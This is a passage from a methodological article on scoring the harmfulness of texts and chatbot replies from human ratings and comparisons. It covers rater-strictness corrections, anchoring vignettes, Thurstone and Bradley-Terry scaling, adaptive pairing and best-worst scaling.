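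Assigning items at random makes batches equally harmful on average, but one rater's batch can still be more or less harmful than most. If the items' harm has a standard deviation of 25 points, the average harm of a random batch of four typically differs from the overall average by 12.5 points, and that of a batch of 25 by 5 points. Subtracting a rater's average rating removes the error from their strictness but adds an error from their batch, so it helps only when raters differ in strictness by more than their batches differ in average harm.

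Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote a warning from John Langford, who helped run a large machine learning conference in 2012. The organisers tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah point out that each reviewer gives too few scores to estimate their scoring habits well, and that those habits are often too complicated to correct by adding a constant to the scores and rescaling them.

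Comparing raters only on items they have both judged is safer. The two people in the second table agreed on their shared reply, which suggests they are equally strict and need no correction. If one had given it 70 and the other 50, the first would look about 20 points stricter. A single shared item is weak evidence, but a large project can link thousands of raters through many shared items and estimate their strictness all at once.

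### A term for each rater

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this for comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They used a many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and treats each answer as the joint result of the item, the question and the rater. For two neighbouring answers to a question, k − 1 and k, the model is:

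log[p(k) / p(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks answer k over the one just below it. Higher answers always mean more hateful. The right side has four terms:

- θ is the comment's hate speech score, the quantity the researchers want.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. Few comments call for genocide, so a question about genocide has a high difficulty, and only a very hateful comment is likely to get a high answer on it.
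- α is the rater term. A rater with a higher α needs a more hateful comment before giving the same answer.
- τ(k) is the difficulty of the step from answer k − 1 to answer k, which allows some steps to be larger than others.

Take a question with three answers, 0, 1 and 2, where δ is 0 and the two steps have difficulties of −1 and 1. A comment with a score of 1 goes to a strict rater with α = −1 and a lenient rater with α = 1. For the strict rater, the log odds are 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the first step and 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the second. For the lenient rater, they are 1 and −1. These odds give the following probabilities:

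| | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater (α = −1) | 1% | 27% | 72% | 1.71 |
| Lenient rater (α = 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |

An analyst who ignored the rater terms would estimate the comment's score as 2 from the strict rater's average and 0 from the lenient rater's. Including the terms gives an estimate of 1 from either rater's answers.

Kennedy and colleagues call α the rater's "severity", which is confusing because, in the formula above, a high α means the rater is slow to see hate, and a strict rater has a low α. The word probably comes from exam marking, where a severe marker gives low marks. Some other papers use the opposite sign. For example, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) also fits Rasch models to hate speech labels, but there a high rater score means more hate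 labels. Anyone reusing published rater scores needs to check the direction first.

### Ten questions instead of one

The comments and ratings form the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters from the United States. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the ten questions raters answered about each comment. The questions covered its sentiment, whether it was disrespectful, insulting, humiliating or dehumanising, whether it attacked or defended a group, whether it treated the group as inferior, whether it supported violence or genocide, and finally whether it was hate speech. The last question had three possible answers and the others had five.

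Asking ten questions of graded difficulty distinguishes comments more finely than asking one yes/no question. The question about respect distinguishes among the milder comments, and the one about violence among the worst. But ten questions take longer to answer. The median rater spent 49 minutes on 26 comments, nearly two minutes each, and the payment was $7, or about 27 cents per comment.

The design also deals with unequal batches. Each rater got 20 ordinary comments and six from a reference set of 70, chosen to represent levels from supportive to genocidal speech. Four raters were meant to judge each ordinary comment, while the reference comments received far more ratings and linked raters who otherwise had no comments in common. The researchers also spread each batch across the expected range of hatefulness, so that nobody would see only mild or only extreme comments.

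They then removed raters whose answers fitted the model badly. For each rater, they calculated a statistic that compares the scatter of the answers with the scatter the model predicts. A value of 1 is normal, a higher value means more random answers, and a very low value can mean that the rater kept choosing the same options. They kept raters with values between 0.37 and 1.9. They also dropped raters who finished too quickly, had suspicious internet addresses, failed to identify the groups that comments targeted, or had extreme values of α. These checks removed about a quarter of the raters and a fifth of the comments, leaving 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments.

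### What the correction changed

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comment scores. In Rasch analysis, reliability is the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than error. By the usual formula, 94% is enough to separate five or six levels of hatefulness. The reliability of the rater terms was also 94%, which means that the raters differed in strictness by much more than the error in measuring it, not that they agreed. There were therefore real differences in strictness to correct.

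The published results don't compare the corrected scores with plain averages of the same answers, which would show how many comments changed rank. Kennedy and colleagues trained language models to predict the corrected scores. When a model predicted the scores directly, its predictions had a correlation of 0.839 with them. Their preferred design, which first predicted the answers to the ten questions and took the rater's α as an extra input, reached 0.843. This tiny gain can't show that the correction improved the scores, because both models were predicting corrected scores.

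The model also has only one α per person, which moves all of that person's answers up or down together, so it can't correct for someone who favours the ends of the scale. Ratings of 10 and 85 have nearly the same average as ratings of 40 and 60, so correcting for strictness leaves the two pairs almost as different as before.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the corpus to compare language models with people, and they show that the human raters didn't use all the answers as intended. The step difficulties on a five-point question should rise in order. When two neighbouring steps are out of order, the answer between them is never the most likely one for any comment. People's answers to the genocide question had this kind of fault, and the corpus team reduced the question to two options. For their human scale, Sachdeva and Boudol also reduced the questions on status, dehumanisation,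 violence and hate speech to two options, and merged some answers on three others. Together, these changes cut the number of possible answers across the ten questions from 48 to 31.

Agreement statistics may not reveal this problem. Nine language models rated about 6,000 of the comments, and their answers on violence had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 even though the steps were badly out of order. On a scale fixed by the human ratings, all nine models were more likely to rate comments as hateful than the median person was. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models and kept the old cut-off would therefore flag more comments.

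### Fixed cases that show how a person uses the scale

The Rasch model estimates strictness from whatever items raters happen to share. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed writing shared items for this purpose. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The same people then rated invented characters in five short descriptions, which the paper calls anchoring vignettes. All five characters lacked clean water. Alison backs an opposition candidate who is going to win and has promised to fix the problem, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

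In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents claimed more political influence than the Mexican respondents, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. The researchers then recoded each answer by its position among the person's own ratings of the vignettes. An answer below the lowest vignette became a 1, one level with it a 2, one between the lowest two a 3, and so on. This reversed the order of the countries and showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of Moses.

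King and colleagues also give a formula for numerical answers. If y is the rating to be corrected, and z₁ and z₂ are the same person's ratings of a low and a high vignette, the corrected value is:

(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Suppose that replies A and D serve as the vignettes for the four raters with sliders. Rater 1 gave B a 20, so the corrected value is (20 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 0.27. The other values follow in the same way:

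| | B, raw | C, raw | B, corrected | C, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 20 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Rater 2 | 55 | 70 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Rater 3 | 25 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rater 4 | 55 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Raters 1 and 2 now agree exactly about B and nearly agree about C. Rater 4 still disagrees with everyone else about which is worse, and the correction should preserve that disagreement. The simpler recoding would be too coarse here because it would give B and C the same value for all four raters. That recoding needs more vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, recommends spacing them evenly through the range of likely answers and showing them in mixed order.

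The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that a person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for everything else. It fails if people who feel inferior to the characters set a higher standard for "a lot of say" when rating themselves than when rating the characters. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level in each vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think a vignette is about elections and others think it is about personal connections.

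Response consistency may be easier to achieve for harm than in King's surveys, because raters judge only chatbot replies and never themselves. Vignette equivalence is harder, since people disagree about harm itself. If Rater 3 found D less shocking and gave it a 60 instead of an 85, the corrected value for C would rise from 0.50 to 0.73, even if Rater 3's opinion of C and every other reply stayed the same. Vignettes for harm therefore need to be cases on which people agree.

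The correction can still help when its assumptions are slightly wrong. Suppose a rater is 20 points too high on ordinary items and 15 points too high on the vignettes. Subtracting 15 reduces the error on ordinary items from 20 points to 5. If the same rater were 5 points too low on the vignettes, the correction would add 5 points and raise the error to 25. According to the guide, the first situation is probably far more common, because the same person, with the same habits, rates both the vignettes and the ordinary items.

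It also describes a test of the vignette correction against an eye chart. Slovak respondents did better than Chinese respondents on the chart but rated their own eyesight worse, and the correction restored the chart's order. Harm has no comparable outside measurement. Even in health research, where such checks are sometimes possible, *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* notes that many vignettes in use had never been formally tested for the two assumptions.

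### Ratings can beat their own order

Every correction so far assumes something about how people distort the scale. A developer who distrusts all such assumptions would still lose useful information by keeping only the order of each person's ratings and discarding the numbers. Wang and Shah prove this even for raters who distort the scale arbitrarily, as long as each rater always gives a higher number to an item that is truly higher.

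In the simplest case, two raters are each randomly assigned one of two items. Neither rater has ranked the two items, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guess. Choosing the item with the higher rating doesn't reliably help, because if one rater's numbers are always above the other's, that choice is always the item the stricter rater received, which is right half the time.

Wang and Shah's method usually picks the item with the higher rating, but leaves some room for chance. If the ratings differ by d, it picks the higher one with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with d but stays below 1. One possible choice is w = d/(1 + d). Suppose a lenient rater would give the milder item a 1 and the worse item a 2, while a strict rater would give them a 6 and a 9:

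| Who gets the worse item | Rating of the worse item | Rating of the milder item | Difference | Chance of picking the worse item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10% |
| Strict rater | 9 | 1 | 8 | 94.4% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the method is right 52.2% of the time. It beats guessing because it gives the higher rating more weight when the difference is larger, and the difference is larger when the strict rater has the worse item. This holds for any two raters because both rate the worse item higher than the milder one. Their possible ratings of the worse item therefore have a larger sum (2 + 9 = 11 in the example) than their possible ratings of the milder item (1 + 6 = 7). Rearranging 9 + 2 > 6 + 1 gives 9 − 1 > 6 − 2, which compares the two differences in the table.

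Wang and Shah show that the random element is essential, because any fixed rule does no better than guessing for some raters. With many raters per item, pairing the raters, applying the random method to each pair and taking a majority vote is guaranteed to beat guessing, but using the mean or median is not.

Despite its guarantee, the method can make more errors than simply choosing the higher rating. In one simulation, a version of it made about 9% fewer errors than guessing when one rater was biased. When both raters were perfectly calibrated, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, whereas choosing the higher rating would have made none. The method also identifies only which item is worse, so it can't calibrate a cut-off. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where a person's ratings may not match their own ordering, and a lot of harm labelling is work of this kind. The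 proof shows that more than the order of ratings can matter, but it gives little reason to use the method on harm ratings.

### When the strict rater is right

Correcting for strictness treats it as measurement error, but a strict rater may have noticed harm that others missed, or may belong to the group that a comment attacks. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on altruism were more likely to rate anti-Black posts as offensive (a correlation of 0.38) and as racist (0.44). Altruism had no significant link to ratings of posts that were merely vulgar, so these raters weren't strict about everything.

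Some raters may be lenient because they think less of the people under attack. Davani and colleagues asked 857 Americans to rate eight social groups on traits such as intelligence and friendliness, and then to label 56 posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point of competence that participants saw in a group on an eight-point scale, they applied about 3% more hate labels to posts about it. Where leniency reflects prejudice, a correction that pulls everyone's ratings towards the average will pull careful raters' ratings towards those of prejudiced raters.

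The objection is partly wrong about what the correction does. If all raters judge all items, subtracting each person's strictness doesn't change any item's average. Raters 1 and 2 gave reply C a 30 and a 70, which average 50. Correcting both raters to their joint average changes these ratings to about 48 and 52, which still average 50. Rater 2's strictness still raises C's score, but it now raises every reply's score equally. The correction matters when only one of them rates C, because C would otherwise get a 30 or a 70 depending on which rater saw it.

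The objection is much stronger when people are strict about only one kind of item. Suppose a rater scores posts against their own group 30 points higher than other people do, and all other posts the same. If posts against their group are half of the batch, a single term for that rater would be 15 points. Subtracting it erases half of a real difference and makes the rater's other scores 15 points too low. Sachdeva and Boudol mention earlier evidence that people label comments differently when the comments target a group they identify with. For language models, they added a separate term for each combination of rater and target group, and 82 of the 126 terms were statistically significant. The same terms could preserve the differences between human raters, given enough ratings of posts targeting each group.

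Ratings alone cannot establish whose strictness is right, and Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that raters can agree closely on a biased judgment. But a Rasch model estimates and records each rater's strictness, so a developer can predict how a typical member of the group a comment targets would rate it, instead of how the average rater would. The developer should be open about this choice of whose judgment counts. Dropping raters because their strictness is extreme, as the corpus team did, is harder to defend. A separate test had already caught people who answered at random, and dropping the strictest and most lenient raters removes their judgments even from the average.

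## How comparisons are turned into scores

Pairwise comparisons avoid much of the trouble with strict and lenient raters, since Raters 1 and 2 would give the same answer about every pair. But the answers contain no scores, so analysts have to infer them from how lopsided the votes are. If 90% of people judge D worse than C, and only 55% judge C worse than B, D is probably further from C than C is from B.

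### Thurstone's nineteen crimes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone applied this idea to the seriousness of crimes. He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and had to guess if two seemed equal. Thurstone supplied definitions because some students in an early trial hadn't known all the terms. He was measuring opinion, and he acknowledged that the students might be quite wrong by an objective standard.

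Vagrancy was judged the least serious offence, and Thurstone made it the zero of his scale. All four sex offences scored above every property offence, so seduction ranked above burglary. Rape scored highest, although 56% of the students judged homicide worse when they compared the two directly. An offence's score depends on its results against all the others, and rape scored higher than homicide against the other 17. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be noise.

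*Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* (Trynes, 1993) reviews the early repeats of the study. In 1966, Clyde Coombs found that rape had dropped to second place and that students now saw crimes against people and property as more serious relative to the other sex offences. A 1977 repeat by Krus and colleagues found that this trend had continued.

*Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (Stone, 2000) gave Thurstone's original pairs and definitions to 260 students about 70 years after his 1927 study. Homicide scored highest and vagrancy lowest. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.51, so the 1927 scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the later ones, though Stone calls the similarity "remarkable". Bootlegging, a prominent crime in the Prohibition years, was the clearest outlier.

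These studies can't show whether students became stricter overall. If the later students had found all 19 offences more serious by the same amount, they would have underlined the same offence in each pair. For the same reason, Thurstone could put the zero of the scale anywhere.

### From noisy impressions to a formula

If someone reads reply D many times, it will seem slightly more harmful on some readings than on others. Thurstone assumed that these impressions follow a normal curve centred on the item's harm score, s. A person who compares D with C forms one impression of each and picks the one that seemed more harmful.

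The difference between two normally distributed impressions also follows a normal curve. Its average is s(D) − s(C). If both impressions have a standard deviation of σ and vary independently, the difference has a standard deviation of √2σ. The person picks D whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with this probability:

P(D worse than C) = Φ[(s(D) − s(C)) / √2σ]

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve to the left of x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. In Thurstone's full law, each item has its own σ, and impressions of two items can be correlated. Case V, the simplest and most widely used version, assumes the same σ for every item and the same correlation for every pair. Since the unit of the scale is arbitrary, analysts can set the denominator to 1, which gives P = Φ(s(D) − s(C)).

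Researchers calculate scores by inverting the formula, which turns each vote share into a gap between two items' scores. A 50% vote means a gap of 0, a 75% vote a gap of 0.67, and an 84% vote a gap of about 1. If people have compared every pair, an item's score is the average of its gaps from all the items.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a logistic curve instead:

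P(D worse than C) = e^s(D) / (e^s(D) + e^s(C)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(D) − s(C)))

The Bradley-Terry model also follows from noisy impressions if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. The difference between two independent Gumbel impressions of equal spread follows a logistic curve. The arithmetic is easy because the odds of D beating C are e raised to the power of the gap between their scores, so adding gaps multiplies odds. Most developers of reward models train them with this formula.

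Suppose that 75% of people judge D worse than C, and 75% judge C worse than B. Each model then predicts how many will judge D worse than B:

| | Gap from C to D | Gap from B to C | Gap from B to D | Predicted vote for D over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 91% |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 90% |

Bradley-Terry multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1. The two models use different units, so only their predictions are comparable. These predictions diverge slowly as the gaps grow. If 75% also judge B worse than A, Thurstone predicts that 98% will judge D worse than A, while Bradley-Terry predicts 96%.

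Thurstone tested his scores by using them to predict the votes. Seduction scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56. In Case V, a gap that size means 76% of students should judge seduction worse, but 82% did. When Thurstone estimated a separate σ for each offence, the prediction rose to 83%. Most of his other predictions were within 6 or 7 percentage points of the vote, though a few were off by 8 or 9. The test wasn't very hard, because he had calculated the scores from the same votes.

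He also pointed out a weakness in his argument. The theory describes one person whose impressions vary from one reading to the next, but his data came from 266 people who each answered once. He had to assume that people differ from one another in the same way that one person's impressions vary. When raters judge harm, the model therefore treats differences in their values as noise.

### When the votes don't fit

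If only 60% of judges say D is worse than B, when the models predict 90% or 91%, the gap could be due to chance with ten judges per pair, but almost certainly not with a hundred. In the latter case, no set of three scores can reproduce the votes.

The judges may still be perfectly consistent. Here are 100 invented people who never change their minds:

| Order, from most to least harmful | People |
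|---|---|
| D, C, B | 50 |
| C, B, D | 25 |
| B, D, C | 15 |
| D, B, C | 10 |

Of these people, 75 put D above C, 75 put C above B, and 60 put D above B. Fitting Thurstone's model to these votes gives evenly spaced scores of 0.31 for D, 0 for C and −0.31 for B. These scores predict that 62% of people would put D above C, 62% would put C above B, and 73% would put D above B. Each prediction is off by about 13 percentage points. The scores alone don't reveal this error, so it is worth using them to predict the votes, as Thurstone regularly did, and comparing the predictions with the actual votes.

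When the votes don't fit the scoring model, the order of two items can also depend on which other items are in the study. *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Preferences Using the Rank and Thurstone Scale* (Dębicka, Mazurek and Ostasiewicz, 2022) reports an example in which 219 Polish students compared ten crimes. In the direct comparison, 67% judged paedophile acts worse than violent rape. A Thurstone scale of five crimes gave the same order, but adding a sixth, kidnapping for ransom, reversed it. This happened because rape's larger margin over kidnapping (94% judged rape worse, compared with 83% for paedophile acts) outweighed its loss in the direct comparison.

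Rape also stays narrowly ahead of paedophile acts on the Thurstone scale of all ten crimes. Bradley-Terry would reverse the order, because it ranks items by their total wins when every pair has the same number of votes. Adding up each crime's shares of the vote against the other nine gives 7.27 for paedophile acts and 7.11 for rape. Thurstone's model gives more weight to very lopsided votes, and rape had more of those. Dębicka and colleagues suggest either removing such a pair from the analysis or treating the two as indistinguishable. For a pair of chatbot replies, the second option seems better, since a developer usually can't drop a reply just because it is hard to place.

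### What the comparisons have to supply

Neither model can produce a full set of scores unless the pairs connect all the items. If people compare only A with B and C with D, their votes don't show whether C is worse than A. Connecting N items takes at least N − 1 pairs, but if those pairs form a single chain, errors build up along it. With 100 judges per pair and about 75% choosing the same item, the estimated gap between neighboring items on the Thurstone scale has a standard error of about 0.14. In a chain of ten items, the standard error of the gap between the two ends is about 0.41. Extra pairs connect items by several routes, so one bad estimate matters less.

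The judges also have to disagree sometimes. If everyone judges D worse than A, the gap could be any large number, and the formula returns infinity. Trynes had this problem when 78 students and army personnel in New Zealand compared ten crimes. After Trynes removed one inconsistent participant, the other 77 were unanimous on 16 of the 45 pairs. They all judged murder worse than every other crime except rape, which seven of them judged worse than murder. Murder's distance from the rest of the scale therefore depends entirely on those seven. For the women students alone, the method couldn't score any crime more serious than theft, the third mildest, because too few usable votes linked the milder crimes to the rest.

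Earlier studies apparently avoided the problem because some people made mistakes. About 2% of Coombs's students judged murder less serious than receiving stolen goods, which Trynes and others attributed to error. Without those answers, the gap would have been infinite. Even when the votes aren't unanimous, a few careless answers can greatly change the scores at the extremes. Raising one item's share of the votes from 98% to 99% adds 0.27 to a Thurstone gap, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.025. Analysts often leave out nearly unanimous pairs, or add a few imaginary votes to each side so that no gap is infinite.

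Each item has to appear on the left about half the time. Suppose a tenth of answers come from people who click the left-hand item without reading, and the rest come from people who judge D worse than C 75% of the time. D gets 77.5% of the votes if it is always on the left and 67.5% if it is always on the right. Randomising the sides gives 72.5%, so neither item gains votes from its position, but the careless clicks still move the vote towards 50% and make the gap look about a tenth smaller than it is. An analyst who has recorded the sides can estimate the effect of the left-hand position and include it in the model.

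Analysts also need a rule for ties. Thurstone made people guess, but Trynes reports the objection that people often protest when they have to choose between items they find equal. If the form allows "equal", analysts can count each tie as half a win for each item. Dropping ties is riskier because it can make a small difference look substantial. If 80 of 100 people say C and D are equal, 15 say D is worse and 5 say C is worse, counting half-wins gives D 55% of the vote, while dropping the ties gives it 75%.

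### Choosing which pairs to show

Each of N items can be paired with N − 1 others, but N(N − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N − 1)/2 different pairs. That makes 171 pairs for Thurstone's 19 offences and 4,950 for 100 items. The 6,000 Reddit comments in Ruddit would make almost 18 million.

Most projects therefore use only some of the pairs. The simplest method is to choose them at random before the work begins. Adaptive methods instead use the answers so far to decide which pairs to show next. They usually favour close pairs, because comparing items that are far apart, such as A and D, has a predictable result and adds little information.

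Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several methods in a simulation with 100 items. Each item had a true value, and simulated judges chose between items with some random error. The judges could also declare a tie, with a probability of one third for equal items and less for items further apart. The researchers then measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true values.

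Swiss InfoGain adapts the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. It starts with random pairs and estimates the chance p that one item beats the other. It then favours pairs with a high p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

Comparing all 4,950 pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain gave a higher correlation with a ninth as many comparisons, and that it also outperformed a Bradley-Terry model fitted to about 550 random pairs. In a second experiment, the Bradley-Terry model outperformed Swiss InfoGain only when fitted to more than 17,500 random pairs.

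The size of the saving is uncertain. The paper gives Swiss InfoGain's budget as around 550 comparisons in the first experiment but nearly 2,500 in the second, and its headline saving of 86% over Bradley-Terry uses the larger number. The published procedure also fits the Bradley-Terry model in only 20 small steps, which is probably too few at 550 comparisons, so the test may have been unfair to Bradley-Terry.

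The simulated judges also agreed on one true order and made only random errors. Real raters have different values, so their answers on a pair may stay close to a 50% split however many people judge it. An adaptive method could keep collecting answers on such a pair that add no information about the order. Adaptive methods also have to wait for each round of answers before choosing the next pairs, whereas random pairs can all be sent out at once.

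### How adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

Exam researchers have more experience with adaptive pairing. In adaptive comparative judgement, examiners compare pairs of essays instead of marking them, and software repeatedly pairs essays whose scores so far are similar. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 judges compare 564 essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97 in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*.

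Separation reliability, which Kennedy and colleagues used for their hate speech scale, estimates how much of the variation in scores is real. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this estimate substantially. Even random data, where the true reliability is zero, gave values above 0.8.

Pairing replies by their earlier results can make equally harmful replies appear to differ. Suppose eight replies are equally harmful and the judges toss a coin for every answer. After one round, four replies have won and four have lost. If the software then matches winners with winners and losers with losers, the two groups have met only four times, and the winners won every time. The model therefore estimates a large gap between the groups. The second round can't correct this, because it contains no matches between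 first-round winners and losers. Random pairing would soon produce such matches, and the first-round losers would win about half of them.

The inflation also occurs with real judges. When examiners compared a set of English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at 16, adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97. Correcting this figure using a full round of comparisons among some of the essays lowered it to 0.84. A non-adaptive study of the essays had a reliability of only 0.72, yet its scores correlated slightly better with outside variables. So the adaptive scores may have been more repeatable, but nothing indicated that they were more valid.

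*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* praises the method but traces a fault in it to the adaptive part of the algorithm. One remedy is to compare new items with a reference set whose scores are already known, so that lucky early results can't inflate the spread of scores. A team labelling harm could also have a second group of raters repeat the whole process, including the choice of pairs, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the answers were random, that correlation would be close to zero, even if the usual statistic was high.

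### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling saves effort because one answer about four items settles five of the six pairs. These five results aren't independent, though, because a judge who mistakenly picks an item as the most harmful can get up to three pairs wrong at once.

Mohammad (2017) used the method in *Word Affect Intensities* to score how much anger, fear, joy or sadness English words convey. For N words, a program made 2N random sets of four words. Each word appeared in eight sets, and no two sets had more than two words in common. Four people judged each set, giving 32 judgments per word. If two words seemed equal, people could pick either.

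*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) says that 1.5N to 2N sets are usually enough for N items, whereas the number of pairs grows with the square of N. For 6,000 comments, 2N is 12,000 sets, which give the order of at most 60,000 of the 18 million pairs. Each comment appears in sets with at most 24 others.

An item's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as the most harmful, minus the share in which they picked it as the least harmful. If a reply appears in 24 judgments, and people pick it as most harmful 15 times and least harmful 3 times, it scores 15/24 − 3/24 = 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1, and researchers often rescale them to between 0 and 1, which turns 0.5 into 0.75. According to Kiritchenko and Mohammad, this simple count gives results similar to those of more sophisticated statistical models.

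The count hides some disagreements. A reply that nobody picks scores 0, and is probably of middling harm. A reply that people pick as the most harmful 12 times and the least harmful 12 times also scores 0, even though people disagree about it.

The scores also depend on the rest of the batch, just as ratings do. Range-frequency theory gave the same item a rating of 60 in a mild batch and 30 in a nasty one. Suppose that judges who never make mistakes see every possible set of four from those two batches:

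| True harm of the items in the batch | Share of sets where **4** is the worst | Share of sets where **4** is the mildest | Score from −1 to 1 | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, **4**, 10 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0, **4**, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0% | 40% | −0.4 | 0.30 |

The item's score falls from 0.70 to 0.30 although nobody's opinion of it has changed. With perfect judges, the count depends only on how many of the other items are milder, so replacing the 10 in the first batch with a 5 would make no difference. Real judges confuse items that are close together, so the scores contain some information about how far apart items are, but scores from different batches still aren't comparable.

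### Judges who go round in circles

If a person judges D worse than C, C worse than B, and B worse than D, the answers form a cycle, and no three scores can agree with all of them. Statisticians count these cycles to see how carefully a person is judging. Ten items contain 120 sets of three, and someone who answers at random will produce about 30 cycles out of a possible 40.

In the New Zealand study, 95% of participants had no more than one cycle. Only about half of Coombs's students came as close to perfect consistency, though they had more offences to compare. Trynes also told participants to be consistent, showed them an example, and let them revise their answers. The low number of cycles may therefore reflect participants' efforts to be consistent rather than settled opinions. Those efforts may also help explain the unanimous pairs, since people who remove their own inconsistencies remove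 some of the variation that the model uses to measure distance.

A group's majority judgments can form a cycle even if each member's judgments are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three replies B, C, D from most to least harmful, another ranks them C, D, B, and a third ranks them D, B, C. Two of the three judge B worse than C, two judge C worse than D, and two judge D worse than B. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model would both give the three replies equal scores, as if everyone had found them equally harmful.

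### Several kinds of harm on one line

Both models place every item on a single scale, but harmful replies can differ in kind. One reply might reveal a neighbour's medical history, while another explains how to drug the neighbour's dog. A rater may be confident in ranking privacy violations, or in ranking harmful advice about animals, but have no settled way to compare the two kinds of harm. If the form requires a choice, the rater will still make one, and the software will record it just like a confident answer.

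Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, found evidence of this in a repeat of the crime study. Eighty students compared ten offences, and their combined answers fitted Thurstone's model extremely well. But the individual answers showed that 69% of the averaged data mixed distinct subgroups of students, who divided the crimes into sets that they couldn't compare in seriousness. Borg concludes that Thurstone's scale describes a regularity in the population, not how an individual judges crimes.

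Good overall fit therefore doesn't prove that the raters share a single idea of harm. If half care most about privacy and half about physical injury, their combined votes may still produce a smooth scale. Another group with the same mix of people would probably reproduce it, so it would look reliable. But a group with more privacy-minded raters would place every privacy violation higher on the scale, even though no individual had become stricter.

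## How much one answer tells in each format

The slider ratings of 2, 30, 38 and 90 for replies A, B, C and D also give the answers to all six comparisons between them, so ratings seem to contain everything that comparisons do, and more. This appears to follow from the data processing inequality, a rule from information theory that no calculation on a set of data can add information about what the data measure. Turning ratings into an order is a calculation, so the order can't be a better guide to harm than the ratings.

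The rule covers only an order calculated from ratings. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue that people who compare two items don't first rate each one and then subtract. A judge who rates B and C on different days might give B a 40 and C a 33, because each number depends partly on the judge's mood and on whatever came just before. A judge who sees both replies together can ignore the numbers and consider which reply is more likely to hurt the dog. That answer is new data, and it may be less noisy than the two ratings.

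### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers, who were randomly given a rating or comparison version and earned 20 cents. In one task, the raters estimated the distance in miles between two American cities, while the others chose which of two pairs of cities was farther apart.

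To put the formats on an equal footing, the researchers turned each person's ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Five tasks had correct answers, so the error is the share of comparisons that were wrong. The last two tasks in the table had none, and there the "error" is how often people disagreed with one another. Some of the figures changed in a later paper, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and the table gives both sets, with comparisons first and ratings second:

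| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, revised | Median time for the whole task, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% v. 46% | 17% v. 20% | 84 v. 144 seconds |
| Areas of circles | 6% v. 18% | 6% v. 17% | 98 v. 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% v. 17% | 13% v. 17% | 31 v. 70 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% v. 31% | 20% v. 29% | 66 v. 134 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% v. 46% | 40% v. 42% | 316 v. 525 |
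| Relevance of images to a search | 22% v. 27% | 31% v. 35% | 105 v. 185 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% v. 31% | 44% v. 42% | 251 v. 342 |

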